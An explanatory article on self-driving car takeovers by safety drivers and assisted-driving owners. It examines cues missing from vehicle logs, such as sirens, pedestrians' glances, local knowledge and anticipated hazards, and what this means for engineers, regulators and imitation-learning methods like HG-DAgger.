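# Safety-driver takeovers triggered by cues outside the vehicle's sensors

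## Safety drivers, takeovers and what the car records

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually employ a safety driver to sit behind the wheel, supervise the car and take control when needed. The car saves data from the seconds around each takeover, and engineers, regulators and people who train driving software later read it to find out what went wrong. Sometimes they can't tell, because the driver acted on something the data does not contain: a siren, a pedestrian's glance, knowledge of the street, or a hazard the driver expected. The same problem arises when people use driver assistance in ordinary cars, as in one well-documented case.

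A Porsche employee was commuting on a winding German road in a car that controlled its own speed while the employee steered. When the car slowed for a bend, the employee pressed the accelerator, took the bend faster and then handed control back. A logger in the car stored the speed, the pedal signal and the location. From those signals alone, an analyst could have concluded that the map showed the bend as too sharp, that another car was pressing from behind or that the driver was in a hurry. The real reason, that the driver simply wanted to go faster, is known only because Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked their 17 participants to record a voice note after every intervention.

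Few unrecorded reasons would be as harmless as a driver's preference for speed. An unrecorded cue is anything the driver acted on that is missing from the data the analyst or learning model receives. The data then show an action without its cause, so the cause has to be inferred. A wrong inference can lead an engineer to look for a fault that never existed, or train a model to brake unnecessarily.

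### Who takes over

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers' main duty was to judge, moment by moment, whether the car could handle the road alone, and to take over before a risk became real. They had trained for weeks or months and passed several rounds of tests. Their employers also wanted useful data from each takeover, but disagreed about how to get it. One driver's company asked its staff to hold back so that engineers could see what the car would do wrong, while another driver's manager wanted staff to take control at the first doubt. The same software on the same street could therefore produce a takeover at one company and none at the other because of instructions that the car's sensors don't detect.

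The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* (March 2024 text) requires the test driver to be an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer. The driver must either control the car or actively monitor it, ready to take physical control at once. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of revised rules, excludes driver-assistance systems from its definition of an autonomous vehicle if they cannot sustain the whole driving task without a person's constant control or active monitoring.

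Owners who supervise driver assistance fall on the other side of that line. On the industry's automation scale of Level 0 to Level 5, their systems are Level 1 (typically speed control alone, as in the Porsche) or Level 2 (speed and steering together). An owner has no employer's takeover policy and no engineer in the next seat. The system also has a narrower job, and many takeovers therefore reflect only its known limits. The Porsche function, for example, was not designed to stop at red lights. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers using assistance. After they excluded turns, lane changes, stops at lights and signs, and clips with unclear road context, 6,206 remained.

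Some datasets mix takeovers by drivers with takeovers by safety testers. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by either drivers or safety testers. Findings from such a dataset apply to a mix of the two groups in unknown proportion.

### How control passes

In a takeover, the driver resumes control by brake, accelerator, steering or switch. A disengagement is the car's change from automated to manual mode, whether the driver or the system started it. The two often happen together. For 23 of the 26 safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, the automation shut off once the driver took control.

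In cars with driver assistance, disengagements are less closely tied to pedal and steering inputs. According to Wang and Zhou, braking commonly ends the automated speed control, while the accelerator may end it or only override it temporarily. A button or stalk can cancel the system without any change in the pedal or steering signals. A search of the records can therefore miss accelerator overrides if it covers only disengagements, or button cancellations if it covers only pedal movements.

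The system can also start a disengagement. The Level 3 test cars described in the Chinese interviews handed control to the safety driver when a situation became too hard. The Level 4 cars instead went into a safe state, for example by pulling over, and left it to the driver to step in.

Published work does not always distinguish takeovers from disengagements. Wang and Zhou, for example, call every logged switch from engaged to disengaged a "takeover". The September 2026 revision of SAE J3016, the standard that defines the automation levels, adds definitions of engagement and disengagement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. Older datasets will keep their own definitions, so readers have to check which events each one counts.

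### From the street to the log

Information about the street passes through several stages before anyone studies it, and some of it can drop out at each stage.

The car's sensors include cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Calling a cue **outside the sensors** is a strong claim, because it means that no device on the car picked it up, and whether that is true depends on the car. Some cars can detect sirens, for example. Waymo (2017) described test minivans with an audio detection system for sirens, and Cruise programmed its cars to slow to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a nearby siren, before the emergency vehicle came into view. Sensors can also miss ordinary objects. One of the Chinese safety drivers had learned from the company that the radar often missed low ones. Another described an intersection where the car kept making the same mistake,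 despite several reports to the engineers. The log may well hold the location of that intersection, but no sensor could detect the driver's memory of earlier failures there.

The next stage is the perception stack, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the road, such as a list of objects and their motion. A cue is **outside the object list** when the sensors caught it but the software made no entry for it, or a wrong one. For example, the software may record a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed, which omits the direction of her gaze even though the camera captured her face. It can also make more basic errors. The commuters whom Schwager and colleagues studied intervened 207 times to correct what the car had sensed about the vehicle ahead. In nearly half of these cases the system had failed to detect a vehicle, and in others it was following the wrong one,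 such as a car parked at the roadside.

Wang and Zhou found a similar mismatch when they reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by drivers supervising assistance systems. In 97 of them, a vehicle ahead that was visible on the video was missing from the recorded signals, or appeared there late or inconsistently. This does not prove that the car's controller lacked data on the vehicle, because the recorded signals may differ from those the car was using. Factory systems do not expose their internal choice of target, and the recordings cannot show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the controller was at fault.

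The car plans a path from this description. The driving model that Ren and colleagues worked with produces 32 candidate paths, each covering six seconds, and picks the one with the highest score. It plans again ten times a second. The model is end-to-end, meaning that one trained network turns sensor data into a path. Its planner uses merged camera and lidar features, and the network detects objects in parallel, so an object missing from the list may still have affected the path. The path is only a series of positions, so it doesn't show whether the car is slowing down for a pedestrian, a speed limit or an object that was never there. The driver can also lack information that the car has. Most of the safety drivers in the Chinese interviews said they could not quickly find out what the car had decided, so a driver may well take over from a car that was already about to brake.

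The last stage is the takeover log, the data the car saves from the seconds before and after a disengagement. Ren and colleagues list sensor observations, scenario information, the model's outputs and the driver's corrections. Each clip from Wang and Zhou has fifteen files: a front-view video, a metadata file, and thirteen tables of signals covering the car's motion, the driver's inputs, the automation's commands and the surrounding traffic. Neither description includes a sound recording or a camera facing the driver. The Porsche logger kept only signals from the car's internal network. The car used both a map and a sign-reading camera to determine speed limits, and when drivers corrected a wrong limit, the researchers often could not tell which of the two had made the error.

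A training team then chooses which parts of the log to feed to its model. Anything it leaves out is **outside the model's inputs**, however well the car recorded it. Simulation is the clearest example, because the simulator records everything and the model can still lack the cue behind a takeover. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on takeovers by a rule-based program that had access to the complete state of the simulated world. The model received only one front camera image, the car's speed, route information and a text prompt. A car closing in from behind would be in the program's data but not in the camera image. *TakeAD* (2025) also relies on an expert program with perfect perception.

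A siren can fit all three descriptions. If the car has no microphone, the siren is outside its sensors. If the car has one but the software fails to recognise the sound, the siren is outside the object list. If the car detects the siren correctly but the team trains the model on cameras and lidar alone, as Ren and colleagues did, it is outside the model's inputs. The first case requires new hardware, the second a better detector, and the third perhaps just a different selection from data the company already holds.

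### Who uses the data

In the companies that Chu and colleagues studied, development teams analysed the takeover records for defects, so drivers had to weigh the quality of the data against safety. An engineer can sometimes ask the driver what happened, at least if they are in the same car or speak soon afterwards.

Regulators and outside researchers, who work further from the event, mostly count disengagements as a rough measure of how well a system performs. The California DMV backed replacing disengagement reports because they included routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the state's new rules on 28 April. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a United Nations working group on data recorders for automated driving wants the recorder to help authorities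 monitor safety performance and identify when the system was in control. A recorder can do the latter without storing the reason for a takeover.

Teams that train driving models also want the data, because a takeover marks a place where the model may have gone wrong and shows what a person did instead. Ren and colleagues used theirs for post-training, the further training of a driving model that already works. Training the model just to copy the recorded driving raised its success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes from 70.87% to 75.30%. So takeover data can help even when nobody has established why each driver stepped in. Unrecorded cues are also most harmful to these teams, since they may process thousands of takeovers without speaking to a single driver.

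### Learning from corrections

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the actions people took in recorded situations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a person drives while the car records its sensor data and the person's actions, and the model learns to produce those actions from the sensor data. Once the model drives by itself, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the line a person would have taken. The training data has few examples from that position, so the next error tends to be bigger.

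DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this problem by collecting examples from the situations the model's own driving leads to. The model drives some or all of the time, and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it reaches. The team adds these examples to the data, retrains the model and repeats the process. This is awkward with human experts because, in the common version, a weighted coin toss decides at each instant whether the expert's action or the model's takes effect, so the car may not respond when the person turns the wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this makes people drive differently and spoils the examples.

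Their alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), trains a model through takeovers much like a safety driver's. The model drives until a human expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over and has sole control until the car is safe again. Only the driving during these recoveries is added to the training data. In the test car, the expert took control by turning a steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button, while a separate safety driver was there to keep the car safe. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the model learned faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or behavioural cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

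Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that a human expert has many sources of information the model lacks. Their model received the car's position, heading and speed, its distance to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. The method stores only those numbers, paired with the human's action, so anything else the person noticed is lost. The numbers were probably enough for stationary cars on a simulated road, but they would leave out more of what matters on a city street.

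In some methods, the system itself requests human intervention. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one, ThriftyDAgger, which does so when a situation looks unfamiliar or the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Such requests can only be based on what the system computes from its own inputs. Human takeovers are not limited to those inputs, which makes them both valuable and hard to interpret.

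Statisticians call this problem hidden confounding, which occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both what the driver does and how well that action turns out. Suppose a safety driver hears an ambulance and brakes at a green light, and the ambulance then crosses in front of the car. The ambulance both caused the braking and made it the right action. If the siren is missing from the data and the recording ends before the ambulance appears, the record shows only a driver braking at a green light before an empty junction. A model that imitates this record may learn to brake at green lights.

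## Sounds, eye contact, local knowledge and anticipated hazards

The remedy for an unrecorded cue depends on why it was not recorded. A microphone would pick up a siren, but it would not capture a driver's reason for braking at a junction where the car had made a mistake the week before.

The cues behind these takeovers fall into four kinds. The car **never sensed** some of them, because none of its sensors responded. It **sensed but did not extract** others, because the software didn't recognise them or the car discarded the result. Some were **in the driver's memory** before the car reached the street. The driver **inferred** the rest from ordinary things in plain view, such as a parked van that might be hiding a child.

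A thought experiment can classify most cases. It replaces the driver with an equally competent newcomer who has never seen the street or used this version of the software. If the newcomer, in the same seat, would have had no reason to take over, the cue was in the first driver's memory. If the newcomer would also have taken over, the next step is to ask whether the car's raw recordings alone would prompt them to do so. If not, the car never sensed the cue. If so, the last step is to compare the driver's reason with a hypothetical perfect list of everything in the recordings, down to where each pedestrian is looking. If the reason is on the list, the software failed to extract it. If it is missing because it concerned something hidden or still to come, the driver inferred it.

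| Kind | A hard example | How to place it |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | A driver stops for a siren behind a building. The car has no microphone, but its camera films blue light flickering in a shop window. | Imagine the same scene without the window. If the driver would still have stopped, the sound was the cue, and the car never sensed it. |
| Sensed but not extracted | A car detects a siren with its microphone and slows down, but never saves the sound. | The log looks much as it would in a car with no microphone. Check what hardware the car has and whether it reacted. |
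| In the driver's memory | A driver slows beside a school at 3.15 pm. The school sign and the time are both in the data. | Show the clip to a driver from another town. If that driver would have kept going, the cue was knowing when the pupils come out. |
| Inferred | A pedestrian walks towards the kerb looking at her phone, and the driver brakes. | A perfect list would include the phone but not the step she might take next. The driver inferred the step. |

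Some takeovers belong in two rows. If the software recorded the pedestrian as a plain box, it missed the phone as well as the inference the driver drew from it, and an engineer would have to fix both problems. The light in the shop window is a proxy for the siren, meaning a recorded quantity that carries some or all of the information in an unrecorded cue. A model could learn to slow down for the light without receiving any sound. Other cars pulling over are also a proxy for a siren.

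### Sounds

Drivers often hear an emergency vehicle before they see it, as Waymo noted when it described its siren detector in 2017. They can tell roughly where the vehicle is and, as the sound grows or fades, whether it is coming closer. The right response depends on this information. Waymo gave the examples of pulling over for a siren from behind and giving way at an intersection for one ahead. A record that lists "siren" without a direction would explain why the driver acted, but not why they braked instead of moving to the kerb.

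A driver who hears a horn knows that somebody nearby is alarmed or annoyed, but not at whom, and so has to look around. Engine and tyre noise reveals that something is moving behind a wall, and electric cars haven't removed this cue. *Hearing What You Cannot See* (Schulz, Mattar and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements showing that electric cars are about as loud as petrol ones at 20 to 30 km/h, because of tyre noise. At lower speeds the difference is only 4 to 5 decibels.

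To locate a sound, software compares its arrival times at different microphones. Suppose two microphones stand side by side, a distance *d* apart, and a sound comes from an angle θ to one side of straight ahead. It reaches the farther microphone later by

Δt = *d* sin θ / *c*

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 0.8 metres apart, a sound from directly to the side arrives 2.3 milliseconds later at the second one. A single pair leaves an ambiguity, since a source ahead and its mirror image behind produce the same delay. Zhong (2023), in *Building Ears for Robots*, explains that movement can resolve it: when the listener's head turns, the change in the delay gives the extra information needed.

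Between buildings, the loudest sound from an approaching car may come from the wrong side. Schulz and colleagues fitted a Toyota Prius with 56 roof microphones and recorded at five T-junctions with blind corners in the centre of Delft. In one recording, a car was approaching from the right, still out of sight, but the strongest sound reached the Prius from about 40 degrees to the left because it had bounced off the opposite wall. A detector that relied on the loudest direction was right in 64% of cases, even though the researchers had made its test easier by leaving out the recordings with no approaching car.

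Their own method used the whole pattern of reflections. It split one second of sound in half and measured, for each half, how much energy arrived from each of 30 directions in front of the Prius. A simple classifier used those 60 numbers to decide whether there was a hidden car on the left, a hidden car on the right, a car already in view, or no car. The classifier was right on 92% of 623 samples with the Prius standing 7 to 10 metres short of the junction. In a further test on 83 recordings, it reached 94% accuracy just before the car came into view, more than a second before a camera-based detector matched it.

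Accuracy fell to 76% when the Prius was rolling towards the junction at about 15 km/h, or 84% when the researchers trained and tested only in the more enclosed type of street. It fell further, to between 53% and 56%, when the classifier was trained on moving recordings from one type of street and tested on the other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about a third. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. One classifier, trained on stationary recordings from the more open streets, missed nearly all the hidden cars in the enclosed streets but still got 66% of the samples right, because most of them had a visible car or no car at all.

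The experiment was small and staged. In most of the stationary recordings, the approaching car was the same Škoda, driven by one of the researchers, and no other motor traffic was using the junction. The experiment does show that the sound of a hidden car can carry usable information before the car appears, but not whether a safety driver behind closed windows uses that information. Still, anyone reviewing a takeover at an apparently empty blind corner should watch the next few seconds of video before calling it a mistake.

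Seven well-placed microphones did about as well as all 56, so a production car would not need that many. Robotaxis have had microphones for years, though some researchers still write as though cars had none. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, described ears as the thing vehicles had so far lacked when it presented a project called The Hearing Car in September 2025. Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system uses several outside microphones to detect sirens and railway crossings, and can often determine which way a siren is travelling before the emergency vehicle is visible. Zoox, where Zhong works, places six pairs of microphones around the edge of its robotaxi. Motional uses microphones to detect sirens, and Autonomous Vehicle International lists a siren microphone among Nuro's newer sensors. Pony.ai's seventh-generation cars carry four microphones, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai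 unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (2025).

A car with microphones can still miss a siren that its driver heard. According to Zhong, the obstacles include wind noise that rises with speed, noise from the car's own engine and air conditioning, the car's body, which blocks sound from the far side, and temperature differences in the air that bend sound. An Electronic Design article on BMW's Level 3 cars describes siren-detection software from the supplier Cerence, which has a stated range of about 300 metres with microphones inside the cabin and 600 metres with microphones outside. An ambulance travelling at 80 km/h needs more than 13 seconds to cover the extra 300 metres. A driver who reacts to a distant siren may take over so early that the log ends before the ambulance arrives.

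Mercedes-Benz also built microphones for emergency signals into Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. When Teslarati reported that siren detection was coming to Teslas, most of them had only one microphone, inside the cabin, with the new Model Y the exception. Tesla has since extended the function to its robotaxis, and its rules on keeping the audio make this the clearest case of a cue that a car can sense but whose recording is then lost.

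According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the car detects sirens so that it can yield to emergency vehicles, but it processes the sound on board. The system cannot save the sound or send it to Tesla, even after a safety-critical event, unless the rider has opted in. However, Tesla collects sound-detection data by default from riders in its invitation-only early-access programme. The notice covers customers' rides, and Tesla may apply other rules when its own staff are testing. Similarly, under Tesla's *Disclaimers* for the Model 3, owners can agree to share recordings of up to 60 seconds, but Tesla does not associate them with the account or the vehicle. An analyst might therefore have a recording of a siren and a record of an unexplained takeover, with no way to connect them.

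Tesla's driving models may also use sound. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a December 2025 talk, Kurek lists audio and vision among the main senses of the company's robots, including those on wheels.

### Glances and gestures

A pedestrian who looks at an approaching car has probably seen it, so a safety driver could reasonably leave the car alone, but take over if the pedestrian is looking the other way and may not have seen it. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a review of research on such encounters, eye contact lets each person know the other is paying attention, and pedestrians commonly use it to signal that they intend to cross.

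People may overestimate how often they exchange glances with drivers. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) asked participants whether they tried to make eye contact with drivers when crossing where there was no traffic light, and 66% said they did. The researchers then showed them photographs of an oncoming car, taken from a pedestrian's position at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine kinds of light. One group of 180 people had to determine whether there was a driver in the car, and another group of 180 whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera.

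In the gaze test, participants answered "I can't see" 87% of the time. The figure was 60% at 5 metres and 91% at 15 metres. When they did give an answer about the driver's gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. When the question was whether a driver was present, 90% of answers at 25 metres were "I can't see". Before taking part, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians could see through a windscreen well enough to make eye contact, and afterwards 53% did.

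AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians usually decide whether to cross based on the car's movement. At 20 miles per hour, a car 30 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds, so a pedestrian who intends to cross in front of it must already have decided. The researchers suggest that people see the car slow down as they look towards it, and afterwards believe they made eye contact. The photographs leave some doubt, because a still image on a screen lacks the movement and shifting reflections of a real windscreen. But the effect was so large that better viewing conditions would probably not reverse it at ordinary distances.

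If road users signal mainly through movement, the gap in the record is smaller than safety drivers' accounts suggest. Cars record their own speed and estimate the speed of the people around them. A safety driver who reports taking over because of "the way she looked at me" may have reacted to a half-step towards the kerb, which the car's object list could well contain.

The experiment by AlAdawy and colleagues tested whether pedestrians can see drivers, whereas a safety driver looks out through the glass at someone standing in the open. The researchers also distinguish looking to see from looking to communicate, and a pedestrian can look towards a driver to communicate without being able to see the driver. They cite a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues (2015) at a pedestrian crossing, where significantly more drivers stopped when the pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the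 pedestrian looked above their heads. The drivers were responding to the pedestrian's face, so a record of positions and speeds could not have distinguished the two conditions.

Eye contact may matter most in the situations that lead to takeovers. Dey and Terken (2017), whose work AlAdawy and colleagues summarise, argue that pedestrians seek eye contact mainly when a car behaves unexpectedly. Test cars sometimes do this by hesitating, stopping short or creeping forward. A pedestrian facing one may look to the safety driver and wait for a nod. The two then settle who goes first, and the log shows a pedestrian who stood still for no visible reason.

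Studies disagree about whether pedestrians will cross in front of a car that seems to have no driver. AlAdawy and colleagues describe a study by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) in which most pedestrians managed to cross in front of such a car, going by its movement alone. In another study, Lundgren and colleagues hid the real steering wheel and installed a dummy one. Many pedestrians indicated that they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nobody could confirm having seen them, while most were willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact. The results may differ partly because the first study observed what people did, while the second relied more on what they said they would do.

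Gestures are less ambiguous and sometimes override every other cue. A police officer can wave a car through a red light, and a road worker can stop one on an open road by raising a palm. In both cases the car's surroundings move as they would have without the gesture, so the objection about vehicle motion does not apply.

Modern cameras capture much of this. Those on Waymo's sixth-generation system have 17 megapixels, which would make an image roughly 5,000 pixels wide. If the lens covered 60 degrees, one pixel would span about 6 millimetres at a distance of 30 metres. A face would be about 24 pixels across and an open eye about five, which is enough to judge where the head is pointing but hardly enough to judge where the eyes are looking. At 10 metres, the eye would be about 14 pixels across. For most pedestrians, software can therefore more realistically estimate head direction than gaze.

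Software can estimate the positions of a person's head, elbows and wrists, and a network can learn to label gestures such as an outstretched arm or a raised palm. The software must also work out whether the person has the authority to direct traffic and whom the gesture is meant for. When an officer waves one queue of cars forward, the drivers in the other queue have to stay where they are.

Driverless cars still have trouble with much plainer signals. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the industry in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Cameras can pick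 up all of these signals, so the problem probably lies in extracting them from the camera data or in deciding how to respond, and adding sensors would not necessarily prevent these failures.

A camera facing the driver could help reviewers investigate a takeover. Tesla uses the cabin camera in its Robotaxis to check for inattention when a safety driver is present. If a company keeps such footage, reviewers would see which way the driver was looking just before the takeover and know which pedestrian to examine, though they would not learn how the driver interpreted what they saw.

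### Local knowledge

A driver may know that a school on the street empties at 3.15, or that a hedge hides a driveway from which a neighbour reverses without looking. Local knowledge can also include how the car behaves in a particular place. One Chinese safety driver knew an intersection where the car kept making the same mistake. This was knowledge about one company's software, which a visitor could not have gained by watching the intersection.

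Maps can supply some of the local knowledge. The high-definition maps used in automated driving describe a road in far more detail than a navigation map. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gets information on road geometry, traffic signs and unusual events such as accidents and roadworks from such a map, according to Georges Massing, a company executive quoted by the map supplier HERE Technologies. Waymo matches its own detailed maps with live sensor data to determine exactly where the car is, according to Automotive Dive.

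A map of this kind could easily mark the hidden driveway. It could also hold the school's timetable, and the time of day, which every log contains, would then help predict when children are on the pavement. Whether a fact counts as the driver's private knowledge depends on what the company puts in its map. If the map already holds the timetable, a driver who slows at 3.15 is acting on something the car could have used. The neighbour's habits are harder to include because no surveyor would record them, they change when the neighbour moves away, and a driver may have inferred them from a single incident.

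Companies can also pool the records of many cars that have passed the same spot, creating what might be called fleet memory. This is a natural place to keep knowledge about software faults, because companies can use it to count takeovers by location and software version. Suppose that cars running one version pass a junction 200 times and their drivers take over 12 times, far more often than elsewhere, so the junction deserves attention. The engineers release a new version, and drivers take over 11 times in the next 180 passes.

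Continued takeovers at a junction after a repair do not necessarily mean that the repair failed. Drivers who remember the old fault may be taking over before they can see how the new version behaves. The takeover count then reflects their memory, and it can do so long after the fault has gone. Comparing regular drivers with drivers new to the junction would help to separate the two explanations. If the newcomers let the car through without trouble while the regulars keep taking over, the regulars are mainly reacting to the fault they remember. A company that asks its drivers to hold back will find out sooner whether a repair worked, but with some added risk.

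This kind of investigation is harder with data from ordinary owners' cars. Tesla states in its *Disclaimers* for the Model 3 that it stores no location history for individual vehicles except crash locations, although it may collect data on road segments from owners who consent. Going by that description, Tesla could learn that drivers often intervene on a certain stretch of road, but could not easily tell whether ten interventions came from ten strangers or from one resident on the way to work. The difference matters because interventions by ten strangers suggest a problem that anyone can see, while one resident may be acting on local knowledge, such as something about a neighbour.

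### Anticipated hazards

A driver can also make a precautionary takeover, taking control before any failure is visible, to avoid a hazard that they expect but that may never occur.

Software can anticipate some hazards by simple geometry. Waymo (2021) explains that when its system knows the sensors cannot see around a blind curve on a narrow country road, the car slows down. The general principle is to be able to stop within the distance one can see. A car travelling at speed *v*, which starts to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

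*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that can see only 12 metres ahead should not exceed about 34 km/h.

The rule is less useful beside a parked van. The lane ahead may be clear for a hundred metres, so the formula allows a high speed even though somebody could step out from the side. A car that slowed for a possible child behind every parked vehicle would crawl through most residential streets. Human drivers are more selective, and slow for a van outside a playground or one with a pair of feet visible underneath.

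*Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018) reports a simulator study of 24 drivers from the Honda Research Institute. The participants drove past an obstacle, and there was a 30% chance that a pedestrian would walk out from behind it. The researchers lined the paths with other pedestrians to put the drivers on their guard, and examined whether the obstacle's size and position affected how people drove. They recorded the car's position, heading and speed, the obstacle's position and size, and the road layout. Because the participants were driving the simulated car, the study is evidence about anticipation in general, not about takeovers.

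On average, seven runs in ten would have contained no emerging pedestrian. Slowing down can still be sensible on every run, although a reviewer who judged braking by what happened next would have called it unnecessary on most of them. If *p* is the probability that someone steps out, *H* the harm that braking would then prevent and *L* the loss from braking, braking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *L*. At 30%, the harm has to be only a little over three times the loss. At 1%, it has to be more than a hundred times the loss, and a collision with a pedestrian is easily that much worse than a few seconds' delay.

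*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a literature review, finds that experienced drivers detect more hazards than novices and anticipate them better, although the two groups largely agree on which situations are hazardous. Novices look more at the hazards themselves than at their precursors, the earlier signs that a hazard may develop, such as a van that could be hiding a child.

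The review also cites work by Crundall and colleagues that distinguishes hazards by what the driver has to do. In behaviour prediction, the driver must forecast what a visible road user will do, such as a cyclist drifting towards a parked car. In environmental prediction, the driver must infer from the surroundings that something may be hidden there. A third type of hazard requires the driver to divide attention among several possible dangers and then focus on the right one. An object list can include the cyclist's path, which a model can learn to extend, but it has no entry for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, even if it describes the van.

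Some studies in the review attribute novices' difficulty with hazards to where they look, while others find that novices look at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers do but take longer to process it and begin responding. A driving model could similarly fail because the description it receives omits the precursor, or because it hasn't learned what usually follows the precursor, even when the description is complete.

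The information drivers use to anticipate hazards is often in the video. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), 72 people watched recorded traffic and tried to predict whether a particular vehicle would change lanes to the left, change to the right or stay in its lane. People without a driving licence did worst in both accuracy and delay, while those with more than two years' driving experience did best, especially in accuracy. Participants used to motorways also did better than those used to cities. The researchers wanted more experienced drivers in the sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference in sensors cannot explain it because everyone watched the same recordings.

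Training studies support the same conclusion. The review *Driving Education Advancements of Novice Drivers* (2025) reports that RAPT, a programme for novice drivers, can raise their rate of anticipating hazards by more than 30% and improve their visual scanning for up to six months. It also describes an analysis of 19 training studies that found such courses effective for hazards not yet in view. The courses changed where novices looked and what they expected to find there, rather than their eyesight.

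A precautionary takeover can be hard to explain from the log even when the car's cameras recorded everything the driver used. A better camera would not help, because the model needs examples of what parked vans, playgrounds and stray footballs tend to lead to. The takeover itself may be one such example.

To check whether a takeover was triggered by a cue outside the vehicle's sensors, a company can stop the video just before the driver acts and ask experienced drivers who don't know the street what might happen next. If most independently name the same danger, the cue is in the recording. If they see no danger, the driver was probably relying on a sound, on memory or on something outside the camera's view. The company should mix in similar clips in which nobody took over, because people who expect a hazard will find one in almost any street.

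## Finding out why drivers took over

Experienced drivers watching a video can suggest why someone took over, but only the person at the wheel can confirm the reason, and that person may forget it. Researchers have asked drivers to record a note within seconds of taking over, interviewed them long afterwards, studied video of the takeover, and inferred the reason from the car's signals. None of these methods was designed to find cues the car didn't record, and each can miss them.

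### Notes made at the time

The most detailed record of drivers' own reasons comes from the Porsche study. Schwager and colleagues lent test cars for a week of commuting to Porsche employees who already knew the route and the speed-control function. Their voice notes were meant to cover what they did, in what situation, why, and what they would have liked the car to do instead. In 93 hours of driving they intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes, by using a pedal or lever or by changing the target speed. The shares below weight the 17 drivers equally.

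| Reason | Share | What the logged signals could show |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference, such as a higher speed on a straight road or through a roundabout | 53.7% | The new speed and the location, from which an analyst has to guess the driver's taste |
| Traffic outside the function's design, such as red lights and giving way | 27.7% | The braking and the location, without the colour of the light or any crossing traffic |
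| Wrong input, such as a missed vehicle ahead or a false speed limit | 12.3% | What the car had detected, with no picture of the real street to check it against |
| Accidental, unexplained or other | 6.0% | The driver's input and the car's response |

In the doctoral thesis *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, Schwager (2026) counted the interventions in the same data again and found 3,347. The shares were within half a percentage point of those from the earlier count.

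Some of the reasons could only have come from the drivers. On a straight road, someone who presses the accelerator may want to exceed the speed limit, or may be correcting a car that is using the wrong limit. According to Schwager, the signals did not distinguish the two cases, so the label depended entirely on the voice note. The recount also includes 78 accidental interventions, which could easily have been mistaken for deliberate ones in the log. Where a note was missing, the researchers assigned a reason if it seemed obvious from the signals and the location, so some of the reasons attributed to drivers in the dataset are the analysts' inferences. Another 105 interventions remained unexplained.

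The notes are less useful for finding unrecorded cues, because nobody asked the participants what they had seen, heard or remembered. A driver who braked at a roundabout because of a lorry would probably have said "traffic" whether they had seen the lorry or heard it behind a hedge. Schwager grouped the notes into 55 driver intentions, none of which involves a sound, eye contact or knowledge of the street. Schwager created a new label whenever a note fitted none of the existing ones, so the labels should include some trace of a siren if a driver mentioned one, but not if the driver heard it and spoke only of traffic.

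Asking for notes also affects whose reasons end up in the data. Of the 26 participants, Schwager lost four to technical faults and excluded five for poor notes or for not following the instructions, so the dataset leaves out some of the people who were worst at explaining themselves.

In the questionnaires, drivers also gave reasons for not taking over, which a takeover log misses because it records only the takeovers that happened. One participant with a long commute grew tired of intervening and began to accept behaviour they had earlier corrected. Another sometimes felt that correcting the car was futile because it would do the same thing next time.

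### Inferring the reason from the car's signals

Voice notes are impractical for collections as large as Wang and Zhou's 16,446 clips, so Schwager trained software to identify the reason for an intervention from the signals alone, using 3,195 pedal interventions labeled with the help of voice notes. The best version passes the signals through a large set of random filters and feeds the results to a simple classifier, which chooses among 29 reasons. It uses signals from the intervention and from up to ten seconds before and after it.

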